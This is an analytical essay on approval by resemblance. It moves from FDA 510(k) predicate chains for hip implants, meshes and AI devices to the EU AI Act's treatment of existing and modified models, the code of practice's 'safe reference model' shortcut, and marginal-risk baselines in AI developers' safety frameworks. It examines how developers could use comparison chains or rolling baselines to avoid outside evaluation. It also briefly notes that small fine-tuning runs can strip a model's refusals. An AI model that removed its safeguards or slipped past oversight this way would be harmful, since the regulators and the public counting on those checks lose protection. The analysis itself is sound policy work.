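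Copies of the clearance documents show the last steps in the chain. For the version that the FDA cleared in August 2005, Innolitics' *K040627* lists two metal-on-metal hips as predicates, DePuy's own Pinnacle and Wright Medical's Transcend. It also lists DePuy's Ultima, a ball with adapter sleeves. The Ultima was a "unipolar" head, which turns in the patient's natural socket, so experience with it provided no evidence about metal rubbing on metal. In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, with cups of 64 to 70 millimetres and matching balls. According to Innolitics' *K080991*, DePuy presented it as an extension of the existing ASR line and supplied no clinical data.

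In 2005, reviewers had to decide whether the ASR was equivalent to a handful of recent products, and in 2008 whether a larger version was equivalent to the ASR. Nobody had to decide whether a large metal ball in a one-piece metal cup would last for years inside a patient, or to compare the ASR with the 1970s hip implants at the start of the chain of comparisons.

Evidence against the ASR existed by 2008. *Framing the failure of medical implants* dates the first warning to 2007, when Australia's national joint registry reported that surgeons were replacing ASR hips unusually often. DePuy began its recall in August 2010. In a passage quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, Ardaugh and colleagues say the ASR's high failure rate was visible in the Australian data after nine months. They suggest a clinical trial might have revealed it before the device went on sale.

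Under the 1976 law, a hip like this should have needed full approval, because metal-on-metal hips were in Class III. But makers could keep using 510(k) for Class III types that predated 1976 until the FDA called for full applications, which it had not yet done for these hips. The exemption for old devices thus allowed a new one to qualify by resembling an earlier one. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) reports that in May 2011 the FDA ordered manufacturers to study patients who already had metal-on-metal hips. The FDA did not require full approval until 2016.

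### Six old meshes and their descendants

A single scandal may be atypical, so it helps to look at every recent product of one kind. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) traced the predicates of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared by 510(k) from 2013 to 2015, going as far back as the public files allowed. Surgeons use these meshes to support weak tissue, for example in a hernia.

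A typical new mesh cited one predicate, which had entered the market four or five years earlier. That predicate had a median of 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations. Together, the new meshes had 400 different ancestors, 97% of which descended from six products sold before the 1976 law. One of the six, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants. Eleven of the meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and the FDA's public files contain no clinical data for any of them.

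Three of the 400 ancestors had been recalled because of serious faults in their design or materials. By then they had been on the market for three to five years, long enough to become predicates, and 12 of the 74 new meshes with known predicates descended from at least one of them. A recall usually doesn't affect devices descended from the recalled one. The recalled device can also still serve as a predicate unless the FDA itself removed it from the market or a court ruled against it, and companies, rather than the FDA, start almost all recalls.

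A new mesh whose approval traces back to a recalled mesh may not have the same fault. The Composix Kugel, one of the three recalled meshes, had a plastic ring that could break, and a later mesh might use the same fabric without the ring. The chain of approvals shows which later meshes could have a fault, but someone would still have to examine each one to find out whether it does.

After many reports of injuries, the FDA eventually applied an absolute standard to one group of these devices, meshes for pelvic organ prolapse. It moved them into Class III, so that even existing products needed full approval. The remaining products for repairing prolapse through the vagina had all previously passed as equivalent to other devices, but their makers had not shown that they were safe and effective enough, so in April 2019 the FDA ordered the makers to stop selling them.

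### Do recalled predicates lead to recalled devices?

In January 2023 the medical journal JAMA published two studies of this question. Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order to device classes, so a Class I recall is the most serious and means that a product is likely to cause serious injury or death.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied the 156 devices from the 510(k) route that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. They could identify the predicates of 127, and 56 of those devices (44%) had used a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Compared with devices cleared using a matched group of predicates, devices cleared using a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as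 likely to have such a recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

Everhart and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, started from clearances instead of recalls. They used a program to extract the predicates from the files of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, and counted Class I and Class II recalls through 2020. Companies had recalled 4,007 of the devices, or 11.4%. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none, though the estimate is imprecise (interval 2.8 to 15.8). Devices that cited many predicates were also slightly more likely to be recalled.

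Both studies found associations, but neither can show that the choice of predicate caused the later recall. A company often cites its own previous model, and the two may share a factory, a supplier and much of their software. If the same battery fails in both, a full review would have prevented the failure in the new model only if the reviewers had caught the fault. Some complicated devices, such as pumps that deliver drugs into a vein, also fail more often than others whatever their predicates. Matching can remove some of these differences, but it cannot show what would have happened if the FDA had judged the device on its own merits.

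Eric Henry of the law firm King & Spalding raised further doubts in Schmitt's *Expert* (2023), an article for RAPS. The word "recall" covers corrections as well as withdrawals, so a company may have repaired the predicate before anyone copied it. A product may also have been sound when the FDA cleared it and become faulty through a later change. Even so, Henry advised manufacturers to keep monitoring the predicates for their own devices.

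Going by Everhart and colleagues' numbers, banning the worst predicates would also probably achieve little by itself. About 280 of the devices, or 0.8%, had predicates with three or more recalls in progress. Even if those predicate recalls caused the whole 9.3-point increase, they would account for about 26 of the 4,007 recalls. A count of Class I recalls leaves out the ASR XL, one of the best-known failures of the 510(k) route, because the FDA put its recall in Class II.

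### Abolish it or keep it?

In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee, which had reviewed the 510(k) route at the FDA's request, recommended replacing it. It objected that a finding of equivalence does not show that a device is safe and effective if nobody has established that for the predicate. It did not claim that most devices on the market were dangerous. The committee found that the FDA's databases were too poor for the agency to trace the decisions behind its own clearances. Ten years later, *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai, 2021) still described the reasoning behind a device's clearance as hard to unravel.

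Jeffrey Shapiro, a lawyer whose firm advises companies on FDA rules, rejects all this criticism. Shapiro argues that the 1976 law was unworkable, and that FDA officials rescued it by turning an ill-defined transitional measure into an efficient and predictable review. The comparison suits moderate-risk devices, which make up most of the applications, and the agency can ask for clinical data when it has doubts. Ending the link to 1976 let each generation improve on the last. Shapiro considers the use of 510(k) for Class III devices such as metal-on-metal hips a leftover from the transition, which he thinks is irrelevant to how well the route works for the devices it suits.

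The argument from workload is hard to answer. If every device cleared in 2013 had needed full approval, the FDA would have had to grant more than 60 times as many approvals as it did. Many of those devices were modest improvements, and patients would have waited longer for them. Serious failures are also uncommon. Over five years, 156 devices had Class I recalls, while the FDA cleared more than 3,000 devices a year. Shapiro is right that the ASR should not have been eligible for 510(k), but that objection does not apply to surgical mesh, which was in Class II as a moderate-risk product when its problems began.

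How well approval by resemblance works seems to depend largely on how quickly a fault appears and how easily a doctor can replace the device. A hospital will notice a bad thermometer within days and can throw it out. An implant may take years to fail, and removing it means another operation. By then other companies may have cited it as a predicate, as happened with the three recalled meshes. The same question of timing applies to the "similarly safe" models in the EU's rules for AI developers. The evidence favours the Institute of Medicine's position for slow-failing implants, but the case for sending every new thermometer through full approval is much weaker.

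### Advice on choosing a predicate

Neither Congress nor the FDA replaced the route. In November 2018 the agency proposed steering companies towards newer predicates, and considered publishing a list of devices that had relied on predicates more than ten years old. It changed its mind because of public comments. An old implant may have decades of data behind it, whereas old software may lack modern protection against hackers. Everhart and colleagues found that a device was slightly less likely to be recalled if its newest predicate was older, which is consistent with long experience being useful.

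The draft guidance of September 2023 therefore dropped age as the criterion. It advises companies to list all their valid predicates and then prefer one that:

- the maker tested by well-established methods, such as a recognised industry standard
- has continued to perform safely, judging by reports of injuries and malfunctions
- has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use
- has had no recall related to its design

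If no such predicate exists, the company should explain how its own device avoids the known problem. The FDA also wants companies to publish a summary of how they chose their predicate, which would help outsiders trace the chain from one device to the next.

The draft's recommendations do not change the legal test, so a company could follow none of them and still get clearance. They also cover only the predicate, not its ancestors. When Zargar and Carr found a recalled mesh among a device's ancestors, it was on average three generations back, so a company that checked only the immediate predicate would usually have missed it.

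The FDA has not made finishing the guidance a priority. The guidance appears in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the agenda for the year that ended in September, but only on the "Under Construction" list, below two lists of documents that the agency planned to publish. Two companion drafts, on evidence for implants and on the use of clinical data, are on the same list. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the top priorities for the new fiscal year include guidance on AI-enabled devices and on surgical robots.

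### Shorter generations in AI devices

Devices that use machine learning now form chains of their own. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 that the FDA authorised in 2024, most of them for radiology. All were in Class II, and 159 came through 510(k). The other nine took the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device without a predicate. The median review took 151 days for 510(k) and 372 for De Novo, so companies have a good reason to look for a predicate.

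The median predicate was 2.2 years old. At that pace a chain can add four or five generations in a decade, about twice as many as in the mesh study. Companies used 141 main predicates, 50 of which were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. Some of those 50 may still have used machine learning. If a predicate did not use it, reviewers had to accept that replacing conventional software with a trained model raised no different questions of safety and effectiveness. That may be reasonable if both programs measure the same thing on the same scan and the company tests them side by side. But only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both the share of sick patients and the share of healthy patients that the device identified correctly, so outsiders often cannot check how a device compares with its predecessor.

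Similar steps occur in digital therapeutics, which treat patients largely through software. *Mapping the evidence supporting FDA-authorized digital therapeutics, before and after authorization* (2026) reports that the predicate for the over-the-counter Motive Knee Wrap was IntelliHab, a prescription system. Over-the-counter sale removes the protection of having a clinician prescribe the device, even if the hardware stays the same.

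Generative AI, which produces new text or images, fits the 510(k) test less well because one system can perform many tasks, so its intended use is harder to define. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposed approach as "competency-based". If the agency adopts it, developers may have to show what a device can do even when a similar one is already on the market.

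## How AI laws treat existing and slightly changed models

The European Union's AI Act gives existing general-purpose models a deadline to comply, as the 1962 drug law did for most old medicines. It exempts some other existing systems until they change, much like the exemption for old power plants. The EU's code of practice for developers also has a shortcut for new models that resemble accepted ones, which could let comparison chains form.

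### Old systems under the AI Act

Article 111 of the Act gives general-purpose models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, until August 2, 2027, to comply. Newer models must comply from the day of their release. Enforcement starts in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, developers can meet the deadline without retraining an old model to undo past actions where that is impossible. If some information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover, they must disclose the gap and justify it. This fits Shavell's distinction between lasting and repeated precautions, since a developer cannot go back and keep better records.

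High-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, get a more generous exemption. The law firm Cuatrecasas describes it in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account of AI Act amendments that took effect in July. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the high-risk rules start to apply, it can keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, and the system must then meet all the rules for new ones.

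The same amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Because of the exemption, this 16-month delay can have a lasting effect. A hiring program first sold in November 2027 could still be on sale, unchanged and exempt, in 2035, while a rival's identical program first sold in January 2028 would have to comply from the start. The original Act set a final compliance date for exempt systems, in 2030, only for those meant for public authorities.

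Software rarely stays unchanged for eight years, so in practice the modification trigger will determine how long many of these exemptions last. A recital to the Act equates a "significant change" with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the developer did not plan for in the system's first official assessment and that affects its compliance or alters its purpose. But an exempt system never had such an assessment, so there is no plan to compare the change with. A company may also hesitate to make its program more accurate if doing so would end the exemption, much as utilities hesitated to upgrade old boilers.

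A third exemption, which has just expired, gave companies whose generative AI systems were on the market before August 2, 2026, until December 2 to start marking the output as AI-generated. The Commission had proposed a six-month grace period and the Parliament three months, and they settled on four. Cuatrecasas lists no change to the 2027 deadline for general-purpose models.

### Whose model is it after an update?

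Developers keep training models after release, so applying a deadline for "existing" models requires deciding when an updated model counts as a new one. The Commission's guidelines identify a model by its large pre-training run, the first stage of training, in which it learns from vast amounts of text and other data. They treat any further development by the same company as work on the same model, whether before or after release.

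Under that approach, a company that released a model in June 2025 could train it further in 2026, give it new tools and still have until August 2027 to comply. This matters because developers now use later training to teach models to write software and carry out long tasks, as well as to refine them. The updated model may therefore be much more capable than the one on the market when the deadline was set.

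The guidelines have a different test for a company that modifies somebody else's model. The company becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The Commission calls the test indicative, which leaves it some room to depart from the one-third figure.

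Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold for a modification is 2 × 10^25. Three companies modify it, each starting from the previous company's version and using 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. None of them crosses the threshold, although together they have added three-quarters as much computation as the original training. Only a running total would show this, and the last company may not know how much computation the others used.

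Computation is also a measure of effort, so it has the weakness that the MCAS case revealed. A short round of extra training can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, using far less than a third of the computation that the original training took. The test does keep thousands of small firms that adapt a model for uses such as customer service from being treated as if they had built it. Firms that exceed the threshold have less paperwork than the original developer. According to the text reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), their documentation commitments should be limited to the modification.

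### A shortcut for models like an accepted one

Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties under the AI Act because these models pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with their capabilities. The code of practice describes one way to fulfil these duties. The European Commission's page for the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

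Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not guarantee that a developer complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that only official technical standards create a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, so the code is the most detailed guide developers have.

The shortcut is in Appendix 2 of the safety chapter. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains its purpose using Anthropic's Claude models, which include a large model called Opus and smaller ones called Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic trains all three together, shows that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it should have little extra work to do on the smaller models.

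The shortcut is sensible for the smaller models, because they can do less than one that has already had a thorough assessment, and repeating all the work would take testers away from the next Opus. But the appendix does not limit the shortcut to smaller models or to models trained together, so a developer can also try to use it for a successor.

The chapter's drafters, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, call the reference system a "safe reference model". A model can serve as one if it meets three conditions:

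- It was on the market before the chapter's publication on July 10, 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment, with its risks found acceptable and a report sent to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

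A new model can then count as "similarly safe or safer" if it, too, meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in risk.

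The second condition has an exception. A developer may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that do not materially increase the risk.

The developer makes this comparison for one risk at a time. The chapter names four risks that every developer must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A new model that matched its reference model on biology but was much better at hacking would get the shortcut for the weapons risk but not for cyberattacks.

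A smaller model can also be riskier than its scores suggest. If it costs a tenth as much to run, many more people may use it, and a criminal can afford to run many more copies at once. The chapter lists a model's reach and the ease of running it at scale among the possible sources of risk, so a developer that looked only at scores would have misapplied the third condition.

### What the shortcut saves, and what it leaves in place

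For a similarly safe model, the chapter lifts four duties:

- hiring independent outside evaluators to test the model for that risk
- giving independent evaluators free access to the model after its release, so that they can study the risk further
- sending the AI Office an updated report every six months, if the model is similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified
- publishing a summary of the report on the model

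The first of these is the greatest loss for safety, because a developer has an interest in finding that its new model is much like its predecessor, and outside evaluators are the people most likely to disagree. The last of these matters because nobody outside the AI Office could trace the ancestry of AI models whose developers publish nothing. Zargar and Carr could do this for surgical meshes because the FDA publishes its clearance documents.

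The AI Office can use developers' reports and records to trace a long series of models. The developer's report must explain how both the reference model and the new one meet their conditions, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that developers must keep detailed records for at least ten years. Whether anyone will do this tracing depends partly on staff. When the Code's Safety & Security chapter came out, its chairs and vice-chairs warned that the AI Office had too few people and that nobody there had the job of watching where the technology was heading. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they recommended raising the AI safety unit to 100 staff.

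The appendix also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and gaps in the developer's knowledge of the reference model, but it doesn't specify a number. A meaningful margin may be hard to achieve with quick tests, because chance can hide a small gain on a set of 100 dangerous tasks. If the models complete about 40% of the tasks, it would take about 4,800 tasks to reduce the chance variation to one percentage point. A developer with only 100 tasks should therefore treat an apparent tie as a possible increase.

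If a reference model later loses its status, for instance because a serious accident shows that its risks were not acceptable, the developer of any newer model that relied on it has six months to find another safe reference model that the newer one matches, or to complete everything the developer skipped. The 510(k) route has no such rule.

Six months is a long grace period when developers release new models every few months, and customers may have moved on to a successor by the time it ends. But it applies only to the skipped duties. Under another part of the chapter, a developer that finds a model's risks unacceptable must act before proceeding, if necessary by restricting the model or taking it off the market.

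### Can a chain form?

Suppose a developer measures hacking ability by the percentage of dangerous tasks that a model completes, and treats a gain of up to two points as minor. Its first model, R, scores 40% and has a full assessment with outside evaluators. Each of the next five models scores two points more than the one before. Whether all five can use the shortcut depends on whether a model that used it can become a reference model itself.

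| Model | Score | If a shortcut model can be a reference | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40% | Outside evaluation | Outside evaluation |
| A | 42% | Shortcut, compared with R | Shortcut, compared with R |
| B | 44% | Shortcut, compared with A | Outside evaluation |
| C | 46% | Shortcut, compared with B | Shortcut, compared with B |
| D | 48% | Shortcut, compared with C | Outside evaluation |
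| E | 50% | Shortcut, compared with D | Shortcut, compared with D |

If chains are possible, model E can complete a quarter more of the tasks than R without an outside evaluator having tested any model since R. If chains aren't possible, every second model gets an outside evaluation. The baseline still moves, but only to models that have passed their own full assessment.

The text supports both answers. A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the "full" assessment, and the chapter requires a process of that name before the release of every model, including similarly safe ones. The rule on outside evaluation, however, exempts similarly safe models. Model A has therefore arguably completed the full process as it applies to that model, and none of the listed conditions bars it from serving as a reference for B.

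The six-month rule, however, supports a stricter reading. A model whose reference has lost its status may have to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. If parts were missing, the model had not completed the full assessment, so it could not have been a reference model itself. Samwald and colleagues also ask readers to interpret the code in the light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favours the stricter reading too. That reading seems better, but a developer could defend the other in good faith.

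If chains are allowed and R loses its status, model A must get a new reference or catch up within six months. The text also does not specify whether A can still serve as the reference for B in the meantime, or whether any action is required for B, C, D and E.

The code also accepts some reference models that never went through its assessment. Any model on the market before July 10, 2025, can be a reference if it meets the other two conditions, so an entire chain could descend from a model that no outside evaluator had examined. The 1976 device law did the same for old devices, but AI has advanced so quickly that few new flagship models could pass as equal to one from early 2025. Without chains, this exemption now helps mainly small models and will matter less each year, but chains could keep it relevant for much longer.

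Even if chains are possible, the code has a safeguard that the 510(k) route lacks. Developers must define risk tiers by what a model can do, and decide whether each model's risks are acceptable by that standard. If the developer in the example had set a tier at 45%, model C would reach it, however closely C resembled B. The tier is a fixed baseline as long as the developer does not move it. But the developer also runs the tests for whether a model has reached the tier, and on the looser reading no outsider would check them.

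The AI Office could remove the doubt by stating in its guidance that only a model for which no duties were skipped can be a reference. The drafters wanted it to issue guidance on the code continually, with regular reviews of the chapter, such as every two years. A two-year review would fall in July 2027, just before the deadline for old models.

Another exemption depends on models that other companies have released. The chapter's commitment to protect a model against theft does not apply if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. There is little point in guarding a model when a thief could get a better one free. But each time somebody publishes the weights of a stronger model, more weaker models lose this protection, and no regulator has to approve the change. The comparison covers capabilities as a whole, so a model that is weaker overall but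 unusually good at one dangerous task could be hard to classify.

### California leaves the trigger to developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Large developers must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents. These duties have no exemption for models released before 2026, so they apply equally to older models still in use.

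The duty to publish a report about a particular model, by contrast, applies when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A model already on the market when the law took effect needs no report until its developer substantially modifies it, which is a mild form of grandfathering.

The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is big enough to report. Developers may favor a rule that requires fewer reports, just as Boeing's employees preferred a description of MCAS that would mean less work. But because the rule is public, anyone can check whether a developer has applied it consistently or quietly loosened it.

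The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the change. If a framework counts a gain of more than 10% as substantial, a developer releasing a series of 3% updates will never have to report one if it compares each version with the one before, but will have to report the fourth if it compares each version with the last one it reported.

California handles small steps better when it decides which models its law covers. A developer must add the computation used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification to that of the original training run. A model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP is below the threshold. If its developer then makes updates that use 1 × 10^25 FLOP each, the fourth brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the law applies. The developer could not avoid this by splitting the work into smaller updates.

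The running total is less useful when the work passes from one company to another. To count as a frontier developer in California, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to exceed the threshold. If a company downloads a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and uses another 9 × 10^25 FLOP to make it better at hacking, the EU would treat the company as the provider of a new model, because it has used more than a third of the original computation. In California, the company would have no duties as a frontier developer, and the original developer would not have to report on a version it did not make.

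An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have closed much of this gap. It would have treated a company as the developer of a new model if the company spent more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP on fine-tuning a covered model. The compute figure was about a third of the bill's main compute threshold, much like the Commission's later test. The original developer would have kept some responsibility for smaller modifications. Companies that publish their models' weights objected that they could not control what strangers did with the weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

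### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it closer to California's law. Unusually, the version the legislature first passed also covered a model made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, if the original was a frontier model and the computation for the new one cost more than $5 million.

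Distillation is hard to regulate with a computation threshold because the new model can acquire much of the original's ability with a small fraction of its training, and so may fall far below the threshold. It also isn't a modification in the usual sense, because the developer can start from a different model without using the original's weights. New York's first version addressed this with a test based on where a model's abilities came from. This is also a test of resemblance, but it brings similar models under the rules, whereas the EU's code exempts similar models from some of them.

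No federal law yet settles these questions. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 is a company's proposal with no legal force.

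## Measuring the risk a new AI model adds, and against what

A developer can make the same test result look alarming or trivial by choosing what to compare it with. Suppose volunteers without scientific training attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a biological weapon, and 30% of them succeed with help from a new AI model. In this invented example, how much the model adds depends on the baseline:

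| Baseline | Volunteers who succeed with it | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine and no AI | 5% | 25 percentage points |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 8% | 22 points |
| The company's last model | 27% | 3 points |
| A competitor's current model | 32% | Nothing |

The first two baselines are fixed, while the other two rise whenever the company or a competitor releases something better. All four comparisons estimate only marginal risk. Absolute risk also depends on how many people would try to make a weapon, what else they could use and whether the police would catch them.

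A developer may use several baselines at once. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the AI models of 2023 as the baseline for deciding whether a new model reaches one of the company's weapons thresholds. Anthropic also publishes an extra risk analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed. A series of small gains could avoid triggering this analysis, but the company's risk reports, due every three to six months, cover all its public models and must discuss the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. The company considers competitors' models later, when it decides whether to go ahead.

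### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk is usually easier to measure. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), points out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for calculating their probability. Researchers can measure a 25-point gain with a few hundred volunteers, but they can't run an experiment that establishes the chance of a biological attack next year.

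It also avoids blaming a model for dangers that existed without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this case for models whose weights anyone can download. They proposed that anyone who warns of a particular misuse should work through six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
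3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Show what open models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues compared seven published studies of misuse with this list and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make the studies wrong. For example, researchers had warned that language models could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. The same information was already on the internet, and two studies from early 2024 found that a language model gave no significant advantage over internet access alone. Existing defences matter too, because an email filter can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

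Kapoor and colleagues used this method and judged the marginal risk of open image models considerable in the case of fake sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but the models made it much easier for someone with no skill to produce them of a particular person. They judged the marginal risk low for programs that search software for security flaws, but that finding concerned the models of early 2024, and they expected such results to change as models and defences improved.

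They also acknowledged that their framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits against the risks and covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. Fake images show a further difficulty, which is that the added risk depends on the comparison. A new image model is a serious problem compared with Photoshop, but it adds little to what people can already do with last year's equally capable models, which nobody can withdraw from circulation.

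### Ten small additions

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, name these two comparisons. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

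Suppose a company may release a model if it adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The company releases ten models in succession, each slightly more capable than the last and each raising that chance by another 0.1 points. All ten pass if the baseline is rolling, meaning that each model is compared with the level of risk just before its release. By the tenth, the yearly chance is one percentage point higher than at the start, five times the limit. If the baseline is instead fixed at the level of risk before the first release, the second model reaches the limit and the third, at 0.3 points, fails.

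A fixed baseline works here because each model contains the abilities of the earlier ones. It would not work if ten companies each released a different model that added 0.1 points by itself. Each company could pass by comparing only its own model with a world without AI, even though the ten models together would again add a full point. To catch this, somebody has to compare the world with all ten models to the world with none, which amounts to a limit on cumulative risk.

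*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to identify "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk by comparison with "appropriate base cases". This is sound advice, but unless someone else decides which base case is appropriate, the developer in the example could call a 0.1-point increase minimal ten times in a row. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

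A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, argues that it could hold back a company whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If a new laboratory technique makes weapons easier to build, a risk estimate based on 2023 conditions will be wrong even if the AI model hasn't changed. The Forum also recognises the danger of a moving baseline, which it calls "risk creep", and regards the choice of baseline as an open question.

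### What companies may do when a competitor is less careful

Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models when judging marginal risk. The table gives Anthropic's current text and, for the other five, the versions that Williams and colleagues reviewed.

| Company and date of text | Baseline | What depends on the comparison |
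|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Other developers' models and safeguards | Whether to go ahead although the industry's total risk is high |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A dangerous model without comparable safeguards | How strong OpenAI's own safeguards must be |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security | How well to protect a model against theft |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | Whether the model reaches the critical threshold |
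| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models | How much ability the model adds |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | Whether the model gives a "material" advantage |

OpenAI sets the most explicit conditions for lowering a safeguard. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

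This clause may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, describes work on rules for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. If the company adopts that approach fully, showing that a competitor is worse will not be enough, because a safety case must address the risk of OpenAI's own system.

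Anthropic has changed its position most. In 2023 it said it might loosen its restrictions in response to a reckless competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could do so whenever another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment to keep risks below acceptable levels.

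The present version gives up that commitment for the company acting alone. Anthropic explains that its earlier policy promised acceptable absolute risk regardless of what other developers did, which overlooks the exception it had already made for careless competitors. It now promises openness instead. It will acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is limited. If it considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on a marginal argument to proceed, it must explain:

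- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its decision
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide, but if the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. These requirements make it harder to use the argument quietly, but they don't set a level of total risk at which Anthropic would stop while a careless competitor was close behind.

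In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September but kept the right to reduce security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker protection.

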